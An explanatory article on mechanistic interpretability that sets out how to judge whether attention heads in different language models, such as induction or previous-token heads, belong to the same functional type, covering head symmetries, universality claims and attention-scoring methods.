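# How to decide whether attention heads in different language models are of the same functional type

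## What an attention head computes, and why heads cannot be compared by position

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama-2-7B has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned, have described what some individual heads do, and they report finding heads that do the same job in many models. A class of heads said to do the same job is called a functional type. Anyone who claims that a type occurs in two models has to decide that a head in one does the same job as a head in the other, and matching heads by their position in the network does not work.

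### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one vector for every position in the text. Each layer then adds to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

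A typical layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately. Both take the current vectors as input and add their results back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

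Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices, known as query, key, value and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). Write x_i for the residual-stream vector at position i. The head first computes a score for the current position i against each position j that is not later in the text:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Real models also divide the score by the square root of the head's width. A softmax then turns the scores for position i into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. These weights, A(i, j), make up the attention pattern. The head's output is a weighted sum:

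output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j

The query and key matrices affect the head's computation only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices affect it only through the product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

### A head with three tokens

As an example, a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream reads the text "the cat sat". The vectors are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". The QK circuit is a matrix with a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the score is the first number of the current token's vector times the second number of the other token's vector.

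For "sat" the scores are 1 × 0 = 0 against "the", 1 × 2 = 2 against "cat" and 1 × 1 = 1 against itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The same steps for the other two tokens complete the attention pattern:

| Current token | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | – | – |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
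| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Now suppose the OV circuit is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The head's output at "sat" is 0.09 × (2, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.42, 1.58). The model adds this output, most of which comes from "cat", to the vector already at "sat", and the residual stream there becomes (1.42, 2.58).

If we change the OV circuit to minus the identity, the attention pattern stays the same, but the head now writes (−0.42, −1.58) and pushes the residual stream away from "cat". Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore do opposite things, and this also happens in real models.

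### The head types

Six functional types come up again and again in the literature:

- A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward.
- A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token and writes a signal that the token is a repeat.
- An induction head continues a repeated sequence: where the text has contained A followed by B and A comes up again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit.
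- A successor head raises the logit of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday".
- A name-mover head attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output, as with "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".
- A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is already about to repeat and lowers its logit, as with a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".

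Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined the induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They found that in small models it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A model with a single layer therefore has no induction heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described duplicate-token and name-mover heads while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied successor heads in *Successor Heads*, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied copy suppression in *Copy Suppression*.

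Different types of head are defined by different properties. A previous-token head is defined mainly by where it attends. Gould and colleagues identify a successor head from its OV circuit together with the model's first MLP, without using its attention pattern. An induction head has to meet criteria for both its attention pattern and what its OV circuit does.

GPT-2 small also contains a real counterpart of the toy head with the reversed sign. Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to names as name movers do but write in the opposite direction, and called them negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues later studied one of them on ordinary web text and concluded that its main role was copy suppression. The two groups gave the same head different names because they ran it on different text.

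### Why the number of a head carries no information

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both usually counted from zero. The copy-suppression head just mentioned is 10.7, meaning layer 10, head 7. One of the name movers in the same model, 10.0, is in the same layer but has the opposite effect on the names it attends to. The strongest successor head that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B, an open model made for research, is head 0 of layer 12. GPT-2 small has no layer 12, because its twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11.

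These addresses are useful for finding a head again in the same model, but they mean nothing between models. The simplest reason is that an attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026) show this in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. If head 3 and head 8 exchange all four of their matrices, the layer still computes the same function. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. The heads in one layer can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so the model has around 10¹⁰⁴ versions that differ only in how their heads are numbered.

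Exchanging heads preserves the layer's output only if whole heads are moved. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a paper on neural networks that take other networks' weights as input, includes a small numerical check of this. After two complete heads were exchanged, a summary designed to ignore their order stayed the same to within 10⁻¹⁶. Exchanging a single coordinate between two heads changed the layer's output. In the many recent models where several heads share key and value matrices, a reordering must also keep those groups intact.

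Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no reason why training should put the same function in the same place every time, even in two models with the same design and training data. Trott looked at previous-token attention in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, where runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. The pattern appeared around step 1,000 across runs, but its location was much less regular. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, but that is enough to compare their locations.

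Unlike the heads within a layer, layers run one after another, so swapping two of them generally changes the model. Depth could therefore help match heads across models even where head numbers don't, and it seems to help a little. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how total attention is divided among the heads in each of 67 open models, weighting it by the size of what each head writes. They assumed that the heads of different models do not correspond, so they compared models by sorting the heads into ten bins by relative depth. The resulting profiles had a rank correlation of 0.37 between models of different architectures, compared with 0.99 for one model measured on two halves of the documents. To find the counterpart of a head two thirds of the way up one model, choosing a head at the same relative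 depth in another is only slightly better than choosing one at random.

### Why the weights do not line up either

The numbering of heads is arbitrary, and comparing their weights directly is also unreliable, because many different sets of weights describe the same head. Li and Shen show that one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in its key matrix, leaving every score the same. Some ways of encoding position, such as the rotary method, narrow the choice of matrix. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way without affecting the head's output. Two heads can therefore have quite different query matrices and identical behaviour. These changes preserve the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) states that these two products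 completely determine the behaviour of the attention mechanism.

Even the products depend on the coordinates of one model's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if we swap the two coordinates of every vector in the toy head, "the" becomes (0, 2) and "cat" becomes (2, 0). To keep the scores the same, the 1 in the QK circuit has to move from the upper right corner to the lower left. The head attends exactly as before, but no position is nonzero in both the old and new matrices. Some properties of a matrix, such as its eigenvalues, stay the same when the coordinates change, which is why certain weight-based measures use them.

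Models from different families add more obstacles. Their residual streams often differ in width, and QK matrices of different sizes cannot be subtracted from each other. The models also differ in the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 heads, more than twice as many as GPT-2 small. Their tokenizers differ as well. Llama-2-7B splits "Wednesday" into "Wed", "nes" and "day", while Mistral-7B treats it as one token. At the end of that word, a previous-token head attends to "nes" in Llama-2-7B and to the preceding word in Mistral-7B.

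### The same coordinates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so their heads can be compared position by position. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LEMON* while building a monitor that uses attention patterns to detect false statements and is meant to work on models it was not trained on.

The comparison used a feature from earlier work called LookbackLens. For a given head and a given token of the model's answer, the feature is the average attention per token of the prompt, divided by the sum of that average and the average attention per token of the answer so far. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the prompt, and a value near 0 means that it attends mostly to the answer so far. Both models had received data about a restaurant in Santa Barbara that closes on Mondays, and both wrote that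 it was open from Monday to Sunday. The word "Sunday" was part of the false claim in both answers and is a single token in both tokenizers.

Comparing the feature in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at each combination of layer and head gives 1,024 pairs of values. If heads at the same position had the same role, the two values in a pair should rise and fall together, but their correlation was 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the feature was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B.

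One token is weak evidence, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison for 104 false words that appeared in both models' answers. The average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19. The two models had written different answers, so their heads were not processing identical text, which could explain some of the mismatch but probably not most of it. In the measurements by Maiorca and colleagues, how a model divided its attention among its heads on one document correlated at 0.95 with its average over other documents. This is a different quantity from the LookbackLens ratio, but it suggests that a head's share of the attention depends far more on the model than on the text.

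We cannot tell from the low correlation at matched coordinates whether the two models have heads with the same functions. The correlation would be low whether every head in Llama-2-7B had an exact counterpart at a different position in Mistral-7B or none did.

### What a matching criterion has to supply

Telling these two situations apart requires a quantity that means the same thing in both models. Positions in a shared text meet this requirement once differences between tokenizers are accounted for, but head numbers, raw weights and individual coordinates of the residual stream do not. Maiorca and colleagues accounted for the tokenizers by giving every character the value of the token that covers it. They then added up attention over all the heads of a model to measure how much each part of a document receives. On this measure, the average model's correlation with the consensus of the others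 was 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. The same attention weights agreed poorly when sorted by head and depth, but they can be compared by place in the text because every model that processes the text shares those places.

A total over all heads cannot identify any single head, so the common quantity has to describe one head at a time. It could be how much the head attends to the previous token, how it changes the logit of the token it attends to, or how closely its attention pattern matches that of a particular head in the other model on the same text. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies how models handle subject–verb agreement in different languages, describes heads by how much they attend to words in particular grammatical roles and never compares head coordinates across models. Trott regards meeting the same functional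 definition as the minimum for calling two components the same, and treats agreement in position or in timing during training as additional evidence.

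## Deciding what the claim is: weak, partial or strong universality

Testing whether a type of head is universal starts with stating the claim precisely. "Induction heads are universal" could mean that every language model has at least one head that continues repeated sequences. It could also mean that all such heads work in the same way, or that each of them has its own counterpart in every other model. A measurement can support one of these claims without settling the others, so the claim has to specify which property the heads share and which heads and models it covers.

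### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of universality. Under weak universality, models share general principles, but each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary way. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and a circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that computes something from features.

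To find out which form holds, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on a task whose possible features mathematicians had already catalogued. The task uses a group, which is a set of operations where performing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output the single operation, c, that is equivalent to them. In the main example, the operations were the 120 ways of rearranging five objects.

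Each element of a group can be represented as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their product, c. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations of this kind, and these are the features a network could learn. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the result with the matrix for each candidate answer, so that the correct answer gets the highest score.

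Adding hours on a clock is a simple example. Each hour corresponds to a rotation, and adding hours means adding rotations. For 7 + 8, a candidate answer c scores 2 cos(θ × (7 + 8 − c)), where θ is the angle for one hour. If θ is 30 degrees, as on an ordinary clock, 3 o'clock scores 2, 4 o'clock scores 1.73 and 9 o'clock scores −2. If θ is 150 degrees, 3 o'clock still scores 2, but 4 o'clock scores −1.73. Both angles give the right answer by the same method, so two networks that used different angles would share an algorithm but not their features.

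This is roughly what the experiment found. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used the proposed algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they used. In 50 runs on the rearrangement task that differed only in random seed, the networks most often used two of the six non-trivial representations, typically the same two. Other runs used different representations or more of them, and the order in which networks learned them also varied. The researchers saw this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They left open whether the same holds for larger models that perform practical tasks.

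### The level of description

Later work disputed whether the networks shared even the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which used the same set-up, reports no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple case where the matrices are single numbers. It attributes the results to neurons that respond to cosets, which are blocks of related elements, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that individual neurons fit both descriptions, but neither description explains how the neurons work together.

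Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account and tested it on 100 networks trained on the rearrangement task. For each network, they used the account to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without running every possible input. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. A low guarantee alone is weak evidence that a network works differently, but Wu and colleagues also inspected the networks and found that 45 did depart from the account. The stricter account therefore covered only about half of the networks, although all of them had the properties described more loosely in the two earlier studies.

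The stricter account also makes the choice of features look less arbitrary. Two of the representations have matrices of the same size, yet networks learn one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common one and at least 100 for the other. This difference helps predict which features will be common across many runs, but not which ones a particular run will learn.

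Research on a simpler task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n, has moved in the opposite direction, from several algorithms to one. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks learn this task in two ways, which they called Clock and Pizza. A Clock network adds the angles of the two numbers, as in the example above, while a Pizza network averages their positions on the circle. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

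The theorem concerns how a few remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to numbers near regularly spaced points on the circle, and only the correct answer fits all the clusters well. McCracken and colleagues found such neurons in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They compare the differences between networks to those between two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

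This reply to the sceptics supports weak universality but not strong universality. Networks that share the algorithm can use different frequencies (the equivalent of the angle θ), so different runs can still learn different features. The number of frequencies also varies. Most of the networks needed only a few, a number that grows with the logarithm of n, but MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used about n/2.

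Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that Clock and Pizza networks hardly differ even in their internal representations. They examined 703 networks of four designs. In three designs, including Clock and Pizza, the first layer typically arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc. In the fourth, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the first layer arranged them in a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Because the disc is a projection of the torus onto fewer dimensions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as instances of one universal structure, though a researcher who required identical shapes would count two.

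Whether networks count as universal depends partly on how closely one describes them. All networks that add correctly are alike at the loosest level of description, but independently trained networks almost never have matching weights. McCracken and colleagues point out that researchers have often not said what they mean by "similar" internal structures.

A description is informative only if some network that solves the task could fail to fit it. The approximate remainder algorithm meets this condition, because a network that had memorised every sum would not fit it. The same condition applies to descriptions of attention heads. "Moves information from earlier tokens" fits nearly every head, but "attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence" excludes many heads.

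### Two meanings of strong universality

Researchers also use "strong" to mean different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines weak universality as convergence on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if models encode them differently. This is close to Chughtai and colleagues' definition. But for strong universality, the survey requires internal representations to converge towards a shared form, while Chughtai and colleagues require the same features and circuits.

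The same pair of models could meet one definition of strong universality and fail the other. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared separate training runs of small GPT-like models and found that the residual stream was more similar across runs than the attention heads were. The similar residual streams would count as evidence for strong universality under the survey's definition, but the differing heads would count against it under the definition by Chughtai and colleagues.

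The comparison is only suggestive, because Bali and colleagues measured the two similarities on different scales. They compared the heads' attention patterns directly, but for the residual stream they used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Barez and colleagues also warn that recent studies have found evidence from such representational similarity measures to be fragile.

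The phrase "trained in similar ways" also needs a precise definition. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with two common optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which differ in how they keep weights from growing. In the deeper models, heads were considerably more alike across runs with AdamW than with Adam, although the models predicted text about equally well. Strong universality is therefore harder to establish if "similar" training allows any standard optimiser than if it requires the same one.

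### Five claims about attention heads

For attention heads, "universal" can refer to at least five properties. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with induction heads as the example.

| What is similar | What this means for induction heads in two models | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | On the same text, both heads attend from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence | One head attends mostly elsewhere |
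| Input–output behaviour | Both heads also raise the logit of the token they attend to | One head lowers that logit or has no effect on it |
| Mechanism | Both heads find that token using information from a previous-token head | Blocking that information stops one head but not the other |
| Internal features | Both heads read and write the same information, such as "the token before this one was A" | A feature that drives one head has no equivalent in the other model |
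| Number, place and importance | The models have similar numbers of induction heads at similar depths, and removing them does similar damage | The counts, depths or damage differ by more than the claim allows |

The order is only rough. Two models could have the same number of induction heads at the same depths even if the heads used different mechanisms. Some types also skip a row. The definition of a successor head, for example, does not include its attention pattern. Gould and colleagues describe the recurrence of these heads across models as a weak form of universality.

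Papers often use evidence for one row to support a claim from a lower one. Barez and colleagues list recurring attention patterns, along with features and circuits, as support for weak universality, which they define as shared algorithms. But an attention pattern alone cannot establish that heads share an algorithm. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers and negative name movers attend to the same names but have opposite effects. Trott calls the right attention pattern necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head does.

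Trott proposes a somewhat different list, on which components can correspond in function, position, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. Induction heads do well on all of these except the last, for which Trott cites no evidence. The table has no row for when heads form because two heads can do the same job even if they formed at different times. Similar timing can still strengthen the case that two heads correspond. In Trott's Pythia runs, the rise of previous-token attention during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

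### Behavioural and mechanistic induction heads

It is easy to confuse similar behaviour with similar mechanism in induction heads, because researchers define these heads in two ways. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, calls the two definitions mechanistic and behavioural.

The mechanistic definition comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied models with two attention layers and no MLPs. In these models, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, and a head in the second layer attends to positions where that information matches the current token. The behavioural definition comes from Olsson and colleagues, who run models on repeated sequences of random tokens and score each head by where it attends and how it changes the logits.

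A head that meets the mechanistic definition also meets the behavioural one, but the reverse is not always true. For example, a head could match two tokens instead of one. After the sequence X A B … X A, it would find B by matching the earlier X A, which requires information from further back than a previous-token head supplies. On repeated random text, it would still attend to B and raise B's logit like any other induction head. In models that add a representation of each position to the token vectors, a head could also find B by calculating its position. Even in the two-layer models, according to the post, experiments at Redwood Research showed that the heads use many other paths through the network in addition to the simple mechanism.

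Another problem is that random tokens have almost no regularities except the repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may only perform induction on them. Its induction score would not show the more complicated behavior. Olsson and colleagues found heads with high induction scores that also act as translation heads. When the same passage appears in several languages, these heads attend to the corresponding words even where the word order differs.

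Similarly, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small are all in the top 10% on both of the scores that define behavioural induction heads. Wang and colleagues classed 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads but 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers. In the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads affect the name movers through other heads. All four heads meet the behavioural definition, but the two pairs perform different steps of the same computation.

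The scores can also miss heads that rely heavily on earlier text. A reply in the comments on *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes heads in GPT-2 small that depend strongly on distant context but have low induction scores. It is unclear what those heads do.

High scores in two models are good evidence that both have heads that behave alike on repeated random text. Showing that the mechanism is also the same requires tracing what each head reads, for example by blocking the previous-token head's contribution and checking whether the induction head still attends to the right token.

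### At least one head, or a counterpart for every head

Claims also differ in which heads they cover. "Every model has at least one previous-token head" can be true even if the models' other heads are all unrelated. "Every head in model A has a counterpart in model B" is a much stronger claim.

The statistic has to fit the claim. For example, the regular timing that Trott found for previous-token attention is based on the highest value among each model's heads. This maximum can support the claim that a model has at least one previous-token head, judged by attention patterns alone, but it doesn't describe the other heads.

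A claim about counterparts also needs to specify which model's heads have counterparts in the other. Even if each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had its own counterpart among the 336 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 192 heads in the larger model would be left over. The claim should also specify whether two heads in one model may share a counterpart in the other.

Bali and colleagues compared attention heads across separate training runs of the same model design. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of each other run with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts, then averaged these similarities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average across a layer's heads in an eight-layer model fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. They concluded that the universality of attention heads is a matter of degree.

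Partial universality here means a correspondence that holds for a stated fraction of the heads or models examined. The result by Wu and colleagues is an example for models, since their account fitted about half of the networks. The figures from Bali and colleagues could provide an example for heads, but only after setting a cut-off for similarity and counting the heads that have a match above it. An average similarity of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads have counterparts. In a layer of eight heads, four could match perfectly and four have a similarity of 0.40, or all eight could have a similarity of 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.80, half of the heads would have a counterpart in the first case and none would in the second.

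A fraction also gives every head the same weight. Bali and colleagues found that, in later layers, the heads that were hardest to match tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. If this tendency is real, matching 80% of the heads could leave out some of the most important ones.

Each of these claims fails on different evidence:

- **Every model has at least one such head.** A single model without one refutes this. The claim therefore has to state which models it covers: one-layer models have no induction heads, for example. The search also has to include every head and use text on which the type would be active, because otherwise the researcher may simply have missed it.
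- **Every head has a counterpart.** A single head whose best match falls below the cut-off refutes this. With an average of 0.70 in layer 5, at least one head in that layer must have a similarity of 0.70 or less, so the claim fails for attention patterns at any higher cut-off.
- **A stated fraction of heads or models correspond.** A clearly lower fraction in a new sample refutes this. The claim also loses its point if the fraction is no higher than the null baseline, which is the result one would expect with no real correspondence, for example from random heads.

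This claim of partial universality about behaviour is specific enough to test: "At least 90% of language models with two or more layers have a head that passes stated cut-offs for attention and copying on repeated random tokens." The claim would be false if a fifth of the models in a large, representative sample had no such head. Even if all of them had one, the heads might still use different mechanisms.

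## Scoring attention patterns

The most common test of whether a head belongs to a functional type uses a text built so that the researcher knows in advance where such a head should attend. The researcher runs the model on the text and averages each head's attention weight on the expected positions, which gives the head a score between 0 and 1. Whether scores from two models are comparable depends on details of the test that vary between papers.

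### Scores for three types of head

As before, A(i, j) is the weight that a head gives to position j when the current token is at position i. For previous-token heads, any text will do. In a text of T tokens, the expected position is always the one before:

previous-token score = 1/(T − 1) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to T

On the text "the cat sat", the toy head gave "the" a weight of 0.50 at "cat" and gave "cat" a weight of 0.67 at "sat", so its previous-token score is just under 0.6. The score is high partly because there are so few tokens to choose from. Even a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.42 on this text.

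The duplicate-token and prefix-matching scores need a text with repetition. The usual choice is a segment of N random tokens followed by an exact copy, such as K M P R K M P R, where N is 4. At the second M, a duplicate-token head should attend to the first M, and an induction head should attend to the first P:

duplicate-token score = 1/N × Σ A(i, i − N), for i from N + 1 to 2N

prefix-matching score = 1/N × Σ A(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N

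*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses this prefix-matching formula with a segment of 50 tokens. On such a text, a head with uniform attention gives each position a weight of 1/51 (0.020) at position 51 and 1/100 (0.010) at position 100. Its prefix-matching score, the average over the second copy, is 0.014. Its duplicate-token score is the same, because both scores count attention to one position per token.

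A perfect induction head would have a prefix-matching score of 1 and a duplicate-token score of 0, and some real heads come close. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured an induction score of 0.94 for the strongest of the 208 heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

The appendix of the original paper by Olsson and colleagues contains a wording error that could mislead anyone reimplementing prefix matching. It describes the target tokens as those that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which in the example would be the first K instead of the first P. The main text makes clear that the target is the token that induction would predict next.

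### The logit copying score

An attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes, so Olsson and colleagues added a second score. They ran each model on 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct contribution z(t) to the logit of each token t.

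The next step is to subtract the average contribution and apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

r(t) = max(0, z(t) − average of z)

The copying score compares r for the attended token with the total r for all tokens in the sample. After rescaling, it ranges from −1 for a head that raises only other tokens to 1 for a head that raises only the attended token.

Suppose the sample has three tokens. Relative to the average, the head raises the attended token by 3, raises another by 1 and lowers the last by 2. The ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the attended token accounts for 3 of the 4 units of increase, or 75%. Without the ReLU the total would be 2, and the attended token's share would be a meaningless 150%.

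The exact formula for the copying score is less clear. Olsson and colleagues say that their ratio runs from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling, whereas a plain share would run from 0 to 1, so they presumably count the attended token twice in the denominator. The ratio in the example would then be 3/7 and the rescaled score 0.71, while a plain share of 75%, rescaled to the same range, would give 0.50. Researchers could therefore report different copying scores for the same head, depending on which formula they use.

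The ReLU also discards information. A head scores −1 whether it pushes the attended token's logit far down or leaves it unchanged and raises others, so a score of −1 is not enough to identify a copy-suppression head. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the score also covers only the direct path from the head to the logits. A head that promotes a token through later layers can score low.

### Why random tokens, and why both properties

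Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens to rule out a simpler explanation. In ordinary text, a head at the word "peanut" might attend to an earlier "butter" only because the two words often go together. Such a head would seem to perform induction without using the earlier repetition. Random tokens don't have these associations.

They required both prefix matching and copying because the first depends on the QK circuit and the second on the OV circuit, so a head can have one without the other. In their models the two properties tended to occur together, especially in the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, but the correlation was loose. For example, one of their translation heads scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying.

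Some later researchers have dropped the copying criterion. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough. It cites pruning experiments in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly as heads were removed in order of copying score, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent. Aoyama and colleagues measured both properties during training but mainly reported prefix matching, because the two were highly correlated.

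The pruning result is a good reason not to identify induction heads by copying alone, but some heads with high prefix-matching scores don't copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that strengthen them. It also tested prefix matching alone in place of its measure of the whole head, and the simpler measure was worse at finding those examples.

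The choice can greatly change the count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both tests to the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used 30 sequences, each with a start token and 50 random tokens repeated once, and measured copying by comparing the attended token's logit with those of 512 random tokens absent from the sequence. Seven heads met its requirement of being in the top 5% on both scores, whereas about 51 would have qualified on prefix matching alone. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both tests by chance. The two groups of top heads therefore overlap more than expected by chance, but most of the top prefix matchers are not among the top copiers.

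### Average weight or largest weight

An attention pattern can also be summarised by where its largest weight falls, instead of by averaging. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this for translation models, whose encoder heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or just after the current one.

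A head might always give the previous token 0.45 of its attention and never give any other token more than 0.30. Its largest weight then falls on the previous token 100% of the time, so it easily passes the rule. But its previous-token score is only 0.45, because more than half of its attention goes to other tokens.

The two measures can also conflict in the other direction. A head that puts 0.90 of its attention on the previous token at four positions out of five, and almost none at the fifth, has a previous-token score of about 0.72. It fails the rule because its largest weight is on the previous token at only 80% of positions.

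The choice between the rule and the average would have mattered little for the heads that Voita and colleagues found. The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 for every positional head. At most a tenth of those largest weights could have fallen on other positions, so each head must have given its preferred position an average weight of about 0.7 or more. In models with more diffuse attention, the rule shows where a head attends most, while the average shows how much of its attention goes there. The average matters more for the head's output, because that output is a sum weighted by attention.

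TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) shows the code that this common interpretability library uses to detect head types. One option adds up the absolute differences between the actual pattern and an ideal one, and converts the sum to a score from 1 (perfect match) to −1 (complete mismatch). The head that always gives the previous token 0.45 of its attention gives 0.55 too little there and 0.55 too much elsewhere, so it scores about 1 − 0.55 − 0.55 = −0.10. The same head gets 100%, 0.45 or −0.10, depending on the measure.

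### The length of the text

Researchers also use very different amounts of text. Olsson and colleagues put a start token before four copies of a 25-token segment. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses two copies of a 500-token segment with a separator between them. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated 1,000 common tokens once. The score of a head with uniform attention differs more than fortyfold between these set-ups:

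| Source | Test text | Prefix-matching score of uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four copies | 0.031 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 tokens, two copies | 0.014 |
| *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* | 500 tokens, two copies | 0.0014 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, two copies | 0.0007 |

The first figure holds only if one adds up the weights on all the earlier copies. By the fourth copy, a token has three earlier occurrences, and an induction head may divide its attention among the tokens that followed them. If one averaged the weights over every target separately, even a head that attended only to targets would score only 0.50.

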